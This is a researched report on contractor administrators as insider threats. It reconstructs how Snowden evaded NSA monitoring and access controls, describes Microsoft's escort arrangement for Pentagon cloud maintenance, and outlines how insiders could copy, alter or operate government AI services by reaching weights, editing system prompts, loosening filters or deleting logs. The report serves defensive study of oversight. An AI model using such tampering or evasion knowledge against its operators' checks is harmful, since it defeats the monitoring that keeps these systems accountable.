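# Contractor administrators as insider threats to government systems

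## Contractors, administrators and the access that maintenance requires

A contractor administrator works for a private company and maintains computers that a government owns or relies on. The word "contractor" can mean either the company or its employee, and neither belongs to the civil service. System administrators install, repair and configure computers, so they have broader rights to read, change or control them than ordinary users do. These rights are usually called privileged access. An insider threat is the risk that a person with authorized access will cause harm with it, on purpose or by mistake.

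Two episodes made the subject familiar outside the security field. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large number of its files. According to a House committee's review, his mass copying dates to his time as a system administrator for Dell. In 2025 reporters described how Microsoft had engineers in China work on Pentagon cloud systems, with Americans with security clearances, called "digital escorts", entering the commands for them.

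### Why governments hire companies to run their computers

Agencies use contractors partly for reasons of money and skill. The government pays less than technology firms and hires slowly, and an agency that needs forty database specialists for one migration doesn't want to employ them for thirty years. The company that sold a product also usually knows best how to fix it. Cloud computing strengthened this last reason, because an agency that rents computing from Amazon or Microsoft also relies on that company's administrators to run the machines.

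Vetting also favors large contractors. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that answers to the president for background checks, acknowledges that vetting has led many qualified candidates to give up on government work. A large contractor keeps people with clearances on its payroll and can move them from one contract to the next.

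Contractors outsource to each other for similar reasons. According to the March minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee of US officials and contractors that discusses the protection of classified information, a pilot program lets small defense firms and universities do secret and top-secret work on a provider's systems, so they don't have to pay to build their own cleared facilities. Another company's administrators therefore run the systems used for that work.

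The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees these companies. It is responsible for an estimated 90 to 95 percent of US classified contracts and for more than 12,500 cleared facilities, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO).

### How many contractors hold clearances

A security clearance is an official decision that a person is eligible to see classified information up to the Confidential, Secret or Top Secret level. The person gets access later, when a job requires it and an agency briefs them in. Published totals of cleared people differ by millions depending on whether they count those who are eligible or those who have access.

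The newest figure for contractors comes from a DCSA branch chief cited in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026). The branch chief said that about 948,000 industry employees were enrolled in continuous vetting (the automated checks that now follow clearance holders), roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled.

The tables in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's (ODNI) *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) add up to 1,030,280 eligible contractors on October 1, 2019. Of these, 944,974 had access to classified information, half of them at Top Secret. Contractors were about 24 percent of all eligible people but 32 percent of those with access, because the military clears many people who may need classified information some day, while companies generally seek clearances for people whose current work requires one.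 The true number of contractors was higher, since ODNI listed another 316,485 eligible people under "Other", mostly because one of its databases has no field for type of employee.

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, gives larger totals of roughly 5.5 million eligible people in early fiscal 2026 and 2.2 to 2.4 million in access in recent years. Those numbers come from Pentagon data that combine soldiers, civil servants and contractors. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), the data also include people who have left their jobs and omit four intelligence agencies, among them the NSA. GAO (2025) found significant reliability problems in the vetting data that agencies send to ODNI, so a difference of a few percent between any two of these figures probably means little.

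None of the counts separates administrators from other clearance holders, such as welders, analysts and accountants. The counts also leave out administrators who need no clearance because they run unclassified systems. Many of these administrators hold what the government calls public trust positions, in which abuse could damage confidence in the government without affecting national security. The Performance Accountability Council had set September 2025 as the date for enrolling everyone in these positions in continuous vetting, but now expects to have mostly finished by the end of 2026.

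### What an administrator can do that a user cannot

The operating system of a shared computer records who may open, change or run each file, and checks that record whenever an ordinary user tries to use one. An administrator can change the record. Linux skips most of these checks for the administrator's account, and a Windows administrator can take ownership of a file and then grant themselves permission to read it.

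Maintenance requires four powers that administrators can also misuse. They can read other people's files, because backup software must open everything it saves. They can install software, because security patches replace parts of a running system, and the same right would let them install a program that records keystrokes. They can change permissions and reset passwords, because staff arrive, leave and forget their passwords, but anyone who can reset a colleague's password can also sign in as that colleague. They can also edit audit logs, which record who did what on a system and when. On many machines the log is just a file that somebody has to trim before it fills the disk, and the right to trim it also allows an administrator to delete incriminating entries. The usual remedy is to send each entry immediately to a second machine that the administrator does not control.

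Maintenance access is privileged access that an owner grants so that someone can repair, update or monitor a system. It is hard to restrict, because nobody can list in advance which files a technician will need when a database fails. Owners can still limit it by granting rights for an hour at a time, requiring a second person's approval, or encrypting files with keys that administrators don't hold, but these measures slow repairs. Encryption also protects data incompletely, because a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever controls the computer at that moment can read the data from memory unless special hardware shields it.

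### Why a clearance does not cover an action

According to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025), vetting determines whether people are, and remain, eligible to access classified information or hold a sensitive position, fit to work as government or contractor employees, and eligible to access agency systems or facilities. Vetting assesses the person and does not examine any of the thousands of commands an administrator may type in a year.

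The director of the Pentagon office that hears disputed contractor cases told NISPPAC that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably. With a rate that high, a clearance gives an agency little help in deciding which of its administrators to watch. The rate doesn't show that the checks are lax, since employers have reason not to put forward people they expect to fail. The Performance Accountability Council also estimates that about 80 percent of workers in vetting can start work on partial checks, before the final decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data in the previous quarter.

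The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders only once every several years. DCSA retired nearly all of those reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, and continuous vetting has taken their place. It searches records automatically and alerts security staff when something turns up, such as an arrest. This finds problems sooner, but it doesn't monitor what a person does on a computer. Jamison reports that the Department of Homeland Security takes an average of 13 days to review an alert, while an administrator can copy a database in an evening. The Performance Accountability Council rates its own progress on managing personnel risk as "poor" and blames delays in improving continuous vetting.

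Remote work widens the gap in oversight. An industry representative complained to NISPPAC that contractors who work inside government offices increasingly use portable kits to reach SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret-level network, from home. They work there with a clearance but without their employer's oversight.

### Copy, alter and operate

An administrator who turns against a system's owner can do three different things with it.

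Copying means taking a system's contents, as when a technician repairs a clinic's server and goes home with the patient list. The clinic still has its list, so nothing appears to be missing.

Altering a system means changing how it behaves. For example, a technician might adjust a town's parking software so that it drops every fine against his own car but works normally for everyone else.

Operating, in this sense, means using a system without authority. A technician who mines cryptocurrency for himself on a school's computers overnight does this, even if he takes no data and leaves the school's programs unchanged.

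Unauthorized operation, alteration and copying differ in what happens after the owner finds out and closes the account. Unauthorized operation stops, provided the technician left no other way in. An alteration stays until somebody finds it and undoes it. A copy cannot be taken back, and the person who holds it can pass it on. One person may do all three, and altering a system is often the way to keep operating it.

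### The parts of an AI service run for a government

An official who uses her agency's AI assistant first signs in, and her account determines what she may ask and which documents the assistant may search for her. Her question then usually passes through a filter, a separate program that blocks forbidden requests and may also check the answer. The service adds a system prompt before her question. This is a set of standing instructions that she may never see, such as an order to answer only from agency documents. The combined text goes to the model, whose behavior comes from its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The weights are stored on a cloud platform, the software that divides storage and computing among customers, and the platform runs on machines in a data center. Logs record some or all of the exchange.

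Several companies may stand behind that one answer. The division of labor varies from contract to contract, but a common pattern looks like this.

| Part | Who usually maintains it | Routine work that needs privileged access |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | The cloud provider, or a firm that leases it the building | Replacing failed disks and chips |
| Cloud platform | A cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle | Installing patches, moving work off faulty machines |
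| Model weights | The AI developer (OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, for example) supplies them; a cloud provider often stores and runs them | Loading a new version |
| System prompt | The agency, or an integrator, meaning a company that assembles other firms' products into one system | Rewording instructions after complaints |
| Filters | The AI developer, the cloud provider or the integrator | Loosening a filter that blocks legitimate questions |
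| Logs | The cloud provider and the integrator; the agency's security office may keep its own copy | Storing records and deleting old ones |
| User accounts | The agency's computer office, often through a services contractor | Adding and removing staff |

The agency may employ nobody who can inspect the whole chain. The arrangement also means that different workers can do different kinds of harm. A data center technician can reach the disks that hold the weights but cannot read the weights if the provider encrypts them properly. The integrator's employee who edits the system prompt may have no access to the weights, yet can change the output that every official in the agency reads.

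### Four ways an insider causes harm

US rules require cleared contractors to run insider threat programs that cover harm employees do "wittingly or unwittingly", in GAO's words. That wording includes four different situations.

A malicious insider intends the harm, whether for money, revenge or conviction. A coerced insider acts under pressure, such as a threat to his family or a foreign state's order to hand over what he can reach. A careless insider makes a mistake with access rights broad enough for it to cause harm. One common form is the data spill, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. The 815 security violations that DCSA recorded at contractors in fiscal 2025 include spills, but GAO breaks down that total by type of violation, not by intent. An impersonated insider does no harm himself, but someone else steals his password or gets the job under a false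 identity. The contractors' working group on insider threats told NISPPAC that it was drawing up advice on fraudulent applicants.

Vetting helps more with some of the four cases than others. Debts, arrests and foreign ties may give some warning of malice or of openness to pressure, but carelessness seldom shows up in a criminal or credit record. When a thief uses a real employee's account, continuous vetting still checks the employee, whose trustworthiness has not changed. Limits on what any one account can do, and logs that its holder cannot edit, would help in all four cases because they apply to the account regardless of who is using it or why.

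### The question and the evidence

Contractors have abused maintenance access to ordinary government computers. They might also copy, alter or operate AI models that companies run for governments. How far the earlier record applies to these models depends on who can reach which parts of a service, how often people with such access misuse it, and whether anybody notices.

Seven kinds of evidence bear on the insider threat from contractor administrators. Official inquiries can compel testimony and read secret files, but they usually reconstruct a single case. Journalists and their sources have exposed arrangements that no inquiry was examining. Prosecutions supply detail that a court has tested, though only about people who were caught. Audits and statistics cover many organizations and can show whether promised safeguards exist. Threat analyses describe what an administrator could do to an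 AI model, not what anyone has done. Court records, including sworn statements by AI companies, help to establish who can access the AI models the government now uses. Experiments can measure whether reviewers notice a harmful command or an altered model, but under simpler conditions than those in a working agency.

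## Snowden: what the official inquiry reconstructed

The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) is the fullest public account of a contractor administrator who turned against a government system. It covers Edward Snowden's career from his first security clearance in 2005 to his flight to Hong Kong in May 2013 and his asylum in Russia. By the committee's dates, Snowden began copying NSA material in bulk while at Dell, more than eight months before he joined Booz Allen Hamilton. He worked at Booz Allen as an analyst, though many people remember him as an administrator there.

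The committee's staff concluded that Snowden needed no advanced computer skills to gather the files. He used download tools that the NSA kept on its networks for maintenance, his administrator access to other people's storage, and colleagues' credentials.

### How the committee got its information

The House Intelligence Committee's staff spent two years on the case, beginning in August 2014. They requested hundreds of documents, attended dozens of briefings and visited the two places in Hawaii where Snowden last worked. To avoid disturbing a future trial, they did not interview Snowden or anyone the Justice Department might call as a witness against him. Nor did they interview his co-workers and supervisors, speaking instead to intelligence officials who had read reports of interviews with them. The colleagues' memories of Snowden that the committee repeats therefore come from officials'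 accounts of those reports.

In emptywheel's *Working Thread*, national security blogger Marcy Wheeler reviewed the committee's footnotes and objected that much of the personal detail came second-hand from an NSA lawyer. The account of how Snowden copied the files is better supported. It relies largely on emails from the time and on an October 2014 NSA paper about his methods, which drew on the agency's forensic work. However, the NSA had its own reputation to protect when it wrote that paper, and the government redacted most of the passage on how the files left the building.

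The committee published a three-page summary on September 15, 2016, the day before Oliver Stone's film about Snowden opened, and released a redacted version of the full review that December. Its members also wrote to President Obama to oppose a pardon, saying of Snowden, "He is not a whistleblower. He is a criminal" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2016).

Barton Gellman, one of the four journalists who received the files from Snowden, responded to the summary in an essay for The Century Foundation, in which he disclosed his own interest. His best points concern Snowden's biography. The committee claimed that Snowden never earned a high school equivalency diploma, but Gellman had seen the Maryland test report, which listed a diploma number and a score of 3550, well above the 2250 needed to pass. The committee also claimed that Snowden left Army training because of shin splints,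 but Army paperwork that Gellman examined listed stress fractures in both legs. In footnotes to the full review, the committee acknowledged that someone claimed to have seen the diploma records and that untreated shin splints can become stress fractures, but it did not change the summary.

These mistakes don't affect the download records, but they show that the committee relied on an NSA security official's account of an Army discharge when Army records existed. That is a reason for caution about anything in the review that rests only on such interviews.

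### Vetting that missed what the CIA knew

Snowden first worked on CIA systems as a contract administrator for BAE Systems and became a CIA employee in August 2006. According to the House Intelligence Committee, a supervisor at his overseas post documented six counseling sessions about his behavior within roughly six months. In early 2009 he applied to Perot Systems, an NSA contractor that Dell bought later that year.

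On March 31, 2009, the NSA looked up Snowden in Scattered Castles, the database in which intelligence agencies check one another's clearances. It found nothing against him and approved his access a week later. Soon afterwards, an entry about him was added to the database. The government has blacked out what it was, but Wheeler reads the passage as a derogatory report from the CIA. The NSA had already done its check and did not learn of the entry because the function that should have alerted it did not work.

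The CIA did act on the entry. When Dell tried to move Snowden to a job supporting CIA computers in September 2010, the agency refused him access. Dell put him on leave for three months and then found him a technical sales role that needed no clearance.

His periodic reinvestigation came due at about the same time. US Information Services, itself a contractor, carried it out for the government's personnel office and reported in May 2011 that it had found nothing derogatory. After the leaks, the government's counterintelligence office reviewed that work and called it "incomplete". The investigators had not tried to verify his CIA employment or speak to his CIA supervisors. They had also accepted his account of a past security violation and obtained character references only from the two people he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend.

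The CIA had shut Snowden out of its systems about a year and a half before he started as an NSA administrator in Hawaii, but a better check might not have kept him out of the NSA. The committee wrote that it was unclear whether the agency would have treated him differently in 2009 had it known about his CIA record. The public CIA complaints concern quarrels with managers, an unauthorized trip home and an incident with performance-review software. None involves taking documents, and an employer could reasonably have decided that he was just a difficult technician. He also took a polygraph test twice before he moved to Hawaii. The first was inconclusive, and he passed the second.

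### The job in Hawaii and the patch that crashed servers

Snowden started work at the NSA's Hawaii Cryptologic Center at the end of March 2012. He maintained the agency's machines but was employed by Dell, a subcontractor to another company, CACI. Most of the staff had moved to a new building, but the technical support workers remained in the Kunia tunnel, an underground complex from the Second World War. Part of his job was to move large numbers of files between servers that ran SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization. His supervisors called his work "adequate" and complained that he often did not arrive until the afternoon.

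In June 2012 Snowden installed a security patch on a group of servers that supported several NSA sites. The patch crashed the servers, and several sites lost access to the network. A senior technical manager emailed a number of administrators to ask who had installed the patch, and remarked sarcastically that the person should have tested it first. Snowden replied to everyone, accused the manager of "evasion and finger-pointing", and copied in the deputy head of the directorate. The NSA official who managed the contract told him that no contractor was to criticize a government manager, whatever the merits. Three days later Snowden apologized to the manager, who accepted.

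The House Intelligence Committee included the episode as evidence about Snowden's motives, but it also shows what an administrator can change. A subcontractor's technician could alter software on servers that several intelligence sites depended on, apparently without anyone else testing the change. The manager's email suggests that the agency did not immediately know who was responsible, although the manager may have wanted to embarrass the person in front of colleagues.

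### How he gathered the files

The mass downloads began on July 12, 2012. Snowden used wget and DownThemAll!, two free programs that automatically fetch long lists of web pages or files. The NSA had them on its classified networks because administrators need to move many files over slow or unreliable connections. He gave the programs lists of internal web addresses and sometimes wrote short scripts to produce the lists, such as when pages were numbered in order. He took whatever the tools could reach on the NSA's internal network and on the classified pages of other agencies. The House Intelligence Committee stressed that he did not pick out pages about surveillance or privacy.

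Snowden says his managers had approved the collecting. *House Intel Panel Blasts Snowden In New Report* (The Intercept, 2016) recounts that on the day the committee published its summary, he wrote on Twitter that the downloads were for a program named Heartbeat. He gave more detail in his memoir, which *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* (2019) examines closely on Electrospaces, a blog about signals intelligence. In the memoir he describes hoarding posts from the internal bulletin boards of different NSA sites until someone complained that he had exceeded his storage quota. He then offered to share the collection with colleagues, and his boss agreed to let him build a system that would search the networks of the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the Pentagon for new documents and copy them in full, so that Hawaii would still have what it needed if the cable to headquarters failed. Snowden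 writes that "nearly all" of the documents he gave to journalists came through this system, and he calls the sharing idea "the perfect cover".

The House Intelligence Committee's report leaves unclear whether the committee knew about Heartbeat, because two blacked-out passages follow its description of the downloads. The claim that Snowden's managers approved Heartbeat rests on his word, and he has an obvious interest in making it. Still, his account and the committee's are closer than the argument over them suggests. A footnote in the report concedes that he had permission to move large quantities of data across the network, but not for the purpose of taking it away. If Snowden is telling the truth, the agency looks worse, because his managers let him build the collection that he later took out.

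Snowden then went beyond his job by using his administrator rights to search other NSA staff's personal network drives and copy what interested him. Some of the drives belonged to people deciding whether to hire him for another job, and he searched those for personnel files and records about the decision. The government has redacted the number of people whose drives he searched.

Snowden came across some secrets without searching for them. His memoir, *Permanent record* (Snowden, 2019), describes a highly restricted report that he believes only a few dozen people had permission to read. Someone in the inspector general's office had left a draft on a system with a lower security level. The system flagged the file as misplaced and alerted Snowden, whose job was to clean it up. He read it. Restricting who could open the report would not have helped once the draft was on a drive he maintained,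 because the cleanup procedure itself depended on an administrator handling the file.

### The co-worker's password

The best-documented part of the credentials story comes from *Congressional Notification* (Bauman, 2014), a one-page memo to the House Judiciary Committee's staff dated February 10, 2014. Ethan Bauman, the NSA's director of legislative affairs, reported that a civilian employee had admitted to the FBI in June 2013 that he let Snowden use his digital certificate, an electronic credential that identifies a user to the network. The employee knew the NSA had denied Snowden access to the classified material he reached with it. At Snowden's request, the employee also typed the certificate's password at Snowden's computer. According to Bauman, Snowden captured the password without the employee's knowledge and used it to get still more access.

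The employee did not know that Snowden meant to leak anything. The NSA revoked the employee's clearance in November 2013, and he resigned in January 2014. A member of the military and another contractor lost their access in August 2013, but Bauman did not explain what they had done.

Snowden had denied all this a few weeks before the memo. "I never stole any passwords, nor did I trick an army of co-workers," he said in an online question session, which MPR News quoted in its report on the memo. His denial about co-workers holds up fairly well. Electrospaces recalls a Reuters report of November 2013 that put the number of helpful colleagues as high as 25, but the House Intelligence Committee wrote only of "several" and Bauman described just one. His denial about passwords directly contradicts Bauman. The employee's confession can support only the part about the lending, since Bauman says the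 employee didn't notice the capture. Bauman did not explain how the agency established that the capture took place. Electrospaces points out that Snowden does not address the accusation in his memoir.

Nobody in these sources disputes that the network's access rule worked until a colleague of Snowden's got round it. The NSA had refused Snowden access, and the colleague let him through, presumably because a technician asking for help at a terminal did not look suspicious. Anything Snowden opened with the colleague's certificate would probably have been logged under the colleague's name.

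### Why nobody stopped him

In 2012, at least one fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal network drive held far more than most people's and asked what he was doing. Part of Snowden's reply is redacted, but according to the House Intelligence Committee he described a task that fitted his duties, and the matter seems to have ended there. Snowden's own story of a complaint about his storage quota may refer to the same conversation. Reason's *Snowden Used Cheap Software to Collect NSA Documents* quotes intelligence officials as saying that agency officials "briefly challenged" him and that he carried on, which may also refer to it.

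The NSA's automatic alarms also failed to detect the copying. The agency monitored its networks for abnormal traffic, but Snowden's job involved moving large amounts of data between servers, so his copying looked normal. According to MPR News, James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, told senators that Snowden was skilled at "staying below the radar" and admitted that the Hawaii site had weaker security than headquarters. The committee's evidence suggests that Snowden hardly needed that skill for the first stage of the copying, because his duties already explained the traffic.

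In late August 2012, Snowden asked for a hybrid desktop setup. NSA Hawaii was replacing ordinary desktops with "thin clients", which are little more than a screen and keyboard connected to a virtual computer on a central server. To use up ordinary computers it had already bought, the agency let some staff connect to their virtual computers from those instead. Many desks in Hawaii had this setup, so Snowden needed no special approval. He knew that the NSA logged every action on an ordinary workstation connected to its network, but the hybrid setup left a loophole, which he used to get files out. The government has redacted how the loophole worked, and the House Intelligence Committee found no evidence that the NSA had known about this particular weakness.

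The committee argued that fairly simple measures would have stopped him or greatly reduced what he took. It suggested automatically detecting malicious use of tools like wget, disabling removable storage for staff who didn't need it, and requiring a second person for any transfer to removable media, a rule that the NSA was slow to adopt. If Heartbeat existed as Snowden describes it, the detection measure looks weak, because an alarm on bulk downloading would have gone off constantly for a project that his boss had approved, and somebody would soon have told the security staff to ignore it. A second person overseeing transfers only has to ask why the files are leaving, without guessing whether the download was innocent.

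### The move to Booz Allen

Snowden had tried to become an NSA employee before he became an analyst. In September 2012 he passed a test for Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking group. The House Intelligence Committee claims that he had found the test and its answers among the files he had already taken. Gellman doubts this, since new military recruits took the same exam and Snowden was a certified engineer with years of experience. The group offered him a job at around $70,000 a year. He thought he deserved nearly $120,000 and turned it down.

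In December 2012 Snowden wrote to the journalist Glenn Greenwald under a false name, and in January 2013 he contacted the filmmaker Laura Poitras. He was therefore already looking for people to give documents to before he joined Booz Allen in late March 2013.

Booz Allen placed him as an analyst in the NSA's Threat Operations Center, which helps defend US military networks. He studied foreign networks and hackers, and could see more documents than before. His new desk did not have the hybrid computer, so to get the new files out he drove twenty minutes back to his old desk in the tunnel after hours. His new job gave him no reason to visit that building, and the committee concluded that he went only to remove documents. Nobody seems to have questioned why an analyst was using his old administrator workstation at night.

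Snowden and his critics agree that he wanted the job for the access. In his memoir he writes that he wanted to see how analysts used the surveillance systems, and in 2013 he told the *South China Morning Post* that the job gave him access to lists of machines the NSA had hacked. Electrospaces records both statements. His former boss at Booz Allen, writing for The Cipher Brief, remembers him asking twice how to get data from PRISM, the program that collects foreign targets' communications from American internet companies. The boss did not find this odd, because analysts on the parent team at headquarters had that access.

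On May 15 Snowden told his supervisor that he needed two weeks of unpaid leave for medical treatment, and four days later he flew to Hong Kong. The leave ended on a Friday, and Booz Allen began looking for him the following Monday, June 3. On June 5, nearly eleven months after the first mass download, it reported him to NSA security. Greenwald published the first story the same day.

### What the 1.5 million figure counts

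The House Intelligence Committee wrote that Snowden removed more than 1.5 million documents from two classified networks, the NSA's own and one shared by the whole intelligence community. That count excludes 374,000 blank documents he downloaded from an Army message system. By August 2016 the press had published or mentioned less than a tenth of one percent of the total, or fewer than about 1,500 documents.

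Snowden's lawyer, Ben Wizner, called the 1.5 million figure "nonsensical" and argued that officials had counted what his client could have reached. Gellman made the same point by quoting officials. Michael Flynn, who then ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, had said "we assume that he took" everything within his reach. Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, had said that the agency could only count "what he touched, what he may have downloaded". Snowden says the number came from Heartbeat. If so, it measures what an approved program fetched and is much weaker evidence of what he carried out of the building. Officials speaking to *The New York Times* in February 2014 had given a figure of about 1.7 million.

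The published share is also a weak measure of how much Snowden took, because journalists held back much of what they received. The true number lies somewhere between the two figures, and no public evidence establishes it. According to Electrospaces, Snowden gives no number in his memoir.

Because the Pentagon could not tell which documents a foreign government might have, it reviewed all 1.5 million as if they were all lost. The intelligence agencies split the files into three tiers, assessed only those that the press had disclosed, and had no plan to assess the great majority. Wheeler suspects that the agencies stopped because they had grown confident that the remaining files were secure, though the cost of reading them would also explain it. The committee conservatively estimated that the government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars repairing the damage.

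Snowden maintains that he can no longer access any of the files, but other people might be able to. According to a *Harper's* article that Electrospaces summarizes, he mailed encrypted backup copies to several people in the United States before he left Hawaii, and one of them has never been identified.

The committee also claimed that most of the files concerned military and intelligence programs and had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Wizner replied that it was "bad faith" to say this of the documents Snowden actually disclosed. Both could be right, since the committee was describing every file on its list and Wizner only those Snowden gave to reporters. The committee's description is consistent with Snowden downloading everything first and sorting it later. Snowden has said that he checked every document he handed over, but when the comedian John Oliver pressed him on this in 2015,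 he retreated to saying that he understood what he had turned over.

### Motives, and whether he was a whistleblower

The committee's theory is that a workplace quarrel prompted Snowden to act. According to its summary, the mass downloads began two weeks after his reprimand, but the dates in the full review put the gap at nearly three weeks. Snowden has said his breaking point was Clapper's March 2013 testimony to Congress, in which Clapper falsely denied that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The downloads began eight months earlier, so the testimony cannot be why he started them.

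Snowden's memoir gives a different explanation that fits the dates. He writes that he became suspicious about domestic surveillance while working in Japan in 2009, and that by 2012 he had set out to learn whether an American system of mass surveillance existed. Electrospaces treats this as an admission that he was not a whistleblower, because he went looking for wrongdoing before he had found any.

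The review contains some evidence for his version. A co-worker from an earlier posting recalled him saying that the government had overreached on surveillance, which would mean his doubts began before the quarrel over the patch. A colleague in Hawaii, however, remembered that Snowden did not think the NSA was violating Americans' privacy and had no qualms about the legality of its mission. Both accounts reached the House Intelligence Committee through an NSA lawyer, so neither deserves much weight. His search for hiring records is harder to explain as a matter of conscience. After the full review came out, The Intercept reported that Snowden had told his followers he may have been a pain to work with but that the committee had shown "no worse".

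Whether Snowden was a whistleblower depends partly on the definition. The law the committee applied covers people who take evidence of wrongdoing to officials entitled to receive it, such as an inspector general or Congress, whereas Snowden went to the press. He told the European Parliament in 2014 that he had first reported his concerns to more than ten officials, but the committee asked the NSA about this and found no evidence for it. It did find that he had visited a compliance office in June 2012, upset at failing a training course on surveillance rules, and that he had emailed NSA lawyers in April 2013 to ask whether executive orders rank equally with statutes. Emails the NSA released show that the agency also knew of conversations about the Constitution and privacy. The agency's counterintelligence chief judged that these did not amount to raising concerns about NSA spying, according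 to VICE News.

Snowden has also argued that a contractor who complained would have had no protection. The committee replied that the 1998 whistleblower law for intelligence staff covered contractors. It conceded that the law did not explicitly forbid reprisals, but cited a Pentagon regulation that did. In 2015 Robert Litt, then the intelligence community's top lawyer, had called the protections for contractors "complicated" and said that the government could not simply decide whether a company fires someone. Patrick Eddington, a critic of the committee quoted by emptywheel, said that in 2012 the committee had blocked an effort to extend whistleblower protection to intelligence contractors. Snowden could legally have gone to the committee, but with weaker protection than its summary implied.

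### What he might have altered or operated

The committee's findings about Snowden's time at the NSA all concern copying. Its staff set out to learn what he had taken, and in the unredacted text they describe no occasion on which he deliberately changed a system there. They do not say that anyone looked for such changes, though the June patch suggests he could have made them.

The nearest thing to deliberate alteration happened earlier, when he was a CIA employee. The committee's summary accuses him of having "doctored his performance evaluations", but the full review describes only modifying the agency's review software by "manipulating the font". According to Gellman, Snowden had found a security hole in the personnel website and, with his supervisor's permission, showed how an attacker could exploit it. He changed how his evaluation looked on the screen but not its content.

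Snowden used a colleague's certificate to access the NSA's systems without authority, but as far as anyone has shown, he did so only to read and copy information. In his first video interview, in June 2013, he claimed that he could have wiretapped anyone from his desk, including the president. Greenwald later accepted that the law would not have allowed such searches but maintained that they were technically possible. Electrospaces objects that an analyst can search only communications that the NSA has physically intercepted, which rules out a great many people. Nobody has produced evidence that Snowden ran such a search.

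Snowden's former boss writes in The Cipher Brief that every analyst who searched the NSA's intercepted communications, including Snowden, had two auditors who checked their searches. He believes the auditors had nothing to catch, because Snowden took presentations and reports from elsewhere on the network and no raw intercepts. But a *Washington Post* investigation of July 2014, co-written by Gellman, described about 160,000 intercepted emails and instant messages from Snowden's files. Either the auditors missed something or Snowden found the intercepts outside the system they monitored.

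His boss also explains why the NSA normally keeps analysts' and administrators' rights separate. An administrator can reach the servers and an analyst can search the agency's intercepts, so someone with both would hold "the keys to the kingdom". Snowden left the technical directorate on a Friday and started at Booz Allen the following Monday, and his boss thinks it quite possible that some of his old privileges had not been revoked. The committee did not settle the point in the released text. If the old rights were still active, a contractor could search the NSA's intercepts while holding an administrator's rights on its network for about six weeks.

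## Microsoft's digital escorts: what reporters and documents showed

Snowden had both administrator rights and the skill to use them. When Microsoft maintained the Pentagon's cloud, these often belonged to different people. An engineer in China who knew how to fix a fault but had no permission to access the system worked through an American with a security clearance, who might not understand the fix. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, revealed the arrangement on July 15, 2025, nearly ten years after it began.

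Most of what the public knows about Microsoft's escort program comes from one ProPublica reporter, Renee Dudley, and the documents and replies she obtained. One of her early sources was Tom Schiller, a software developer who had worked briefly for Insight Global, a staffing firm that supplied escorts. Schiller believed that Microsoft was collaborating with the Chinese government. In a 2026 ProPublica podcast, Dudley and her colleagues say they found no proof of this. She found a job advertisement for an escort, several Microsoft patents related to escorting, and more than 100 people on LinkedIn with links to the firm or the job. Microsoft then confirmed the program existed, so the basic facts don't depend on Schiller. Details of the daily work depend heavily on one escort working at the time, who spoke anonymously, and on former Microsoft employees who helped design the system and gave their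 names.

### Why Microsoft used escorts

As federal agencies moved to the cloud, the government set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 to review the security of cloud services before agencies bought them. Companies had to explain how they would screen the staff who worked with sensitive federal data. The Pentagon also required anyone handling its sensitive data to be a US citizen, a US national or a permanent resident.

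Microsoft had engineers all over the world, with large operations in India, China and the European Union. It gave the problem to Indy Crowley, a senior program manager who knew the federal rules well. Crowley told ProPublica that he went to FedRAMP's leaders and argued that a global workforce added little risk. He once asked a FedRAMP official whether only US citizens had written the code in products the government bought from other suppliers, such as IBM, and the official couldn't say.

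Crowley had a point, since the government already depended on software from companies that employ people in many countries. Software usually goes through testing before release, though, and many customers receive the same version, so a malicious change has to get past a lot of people. But a maintenance command can run on one live system minutes after somebody writes it.

According to Crowley, Pentagon officials made more demands than any other customer. They asked who would be "behind the curtain" and suggested that Microsoft hire US citizens to maintain the federal cloud. Crowley considered this a nonstarter because the extra labor costs would have made moving to the cloud too expensive for the government. Escorts became "the path of least resistance". Microsoft did not respond to ProPublica's questions about his account, and nobody has published an estimate of what a team of US citizens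 would have cost.

A former Microsoft employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy told ProPublica that they had opposed the escort idea as too risky, and that Crowley and Tom Keane, then head of Microsoft's cloud platform, dismissed the concerns. Crowley did not remember the discussion, and Keane did not respond. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the concept, said that escorts let Microsoft "go to market faster".

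In June 2016 Microsoft announced that FedRAMP had authorized it to handle some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data. Around that time it turned to contacts at the defense company Lockheed Martin to hire the first escorts. A project manager on that contract doubted that people with the "right eyes" would take the job for what Microsoft was willing to pay. Microsoft later added other subcontractors, mostly staffing companies. ProPublica identified Insight Global and ASM Research, which is owned by the consulting company Accenture.

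### One support ticket, step by step

If a Microsoft cloud product used by the Pentagon has a bug, an engineer in China might file an online ticket to take on the work, which an escort in the United States then picks up. They meet on Microsoft Teams, where the engineer briefly describes the job, such as installing an update, changing a firewall or reading logs to find the cause of a problem. The engineer then sends commands to the escort, who copies and pastes them into the federal cloud system with limited inspection, according to ProPublica. An escort who suspects something can end the session and file an incident report.

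Foreign engineers never sign in to the government's system, but people involved in the work told ProPublica that the engineers knew details of the federal cloud that a hacker could exploit. An escort can stop engineers from opening a customer's files but can hardly keep them from learning how the system is set up, because they would need some of those details to make repairs.

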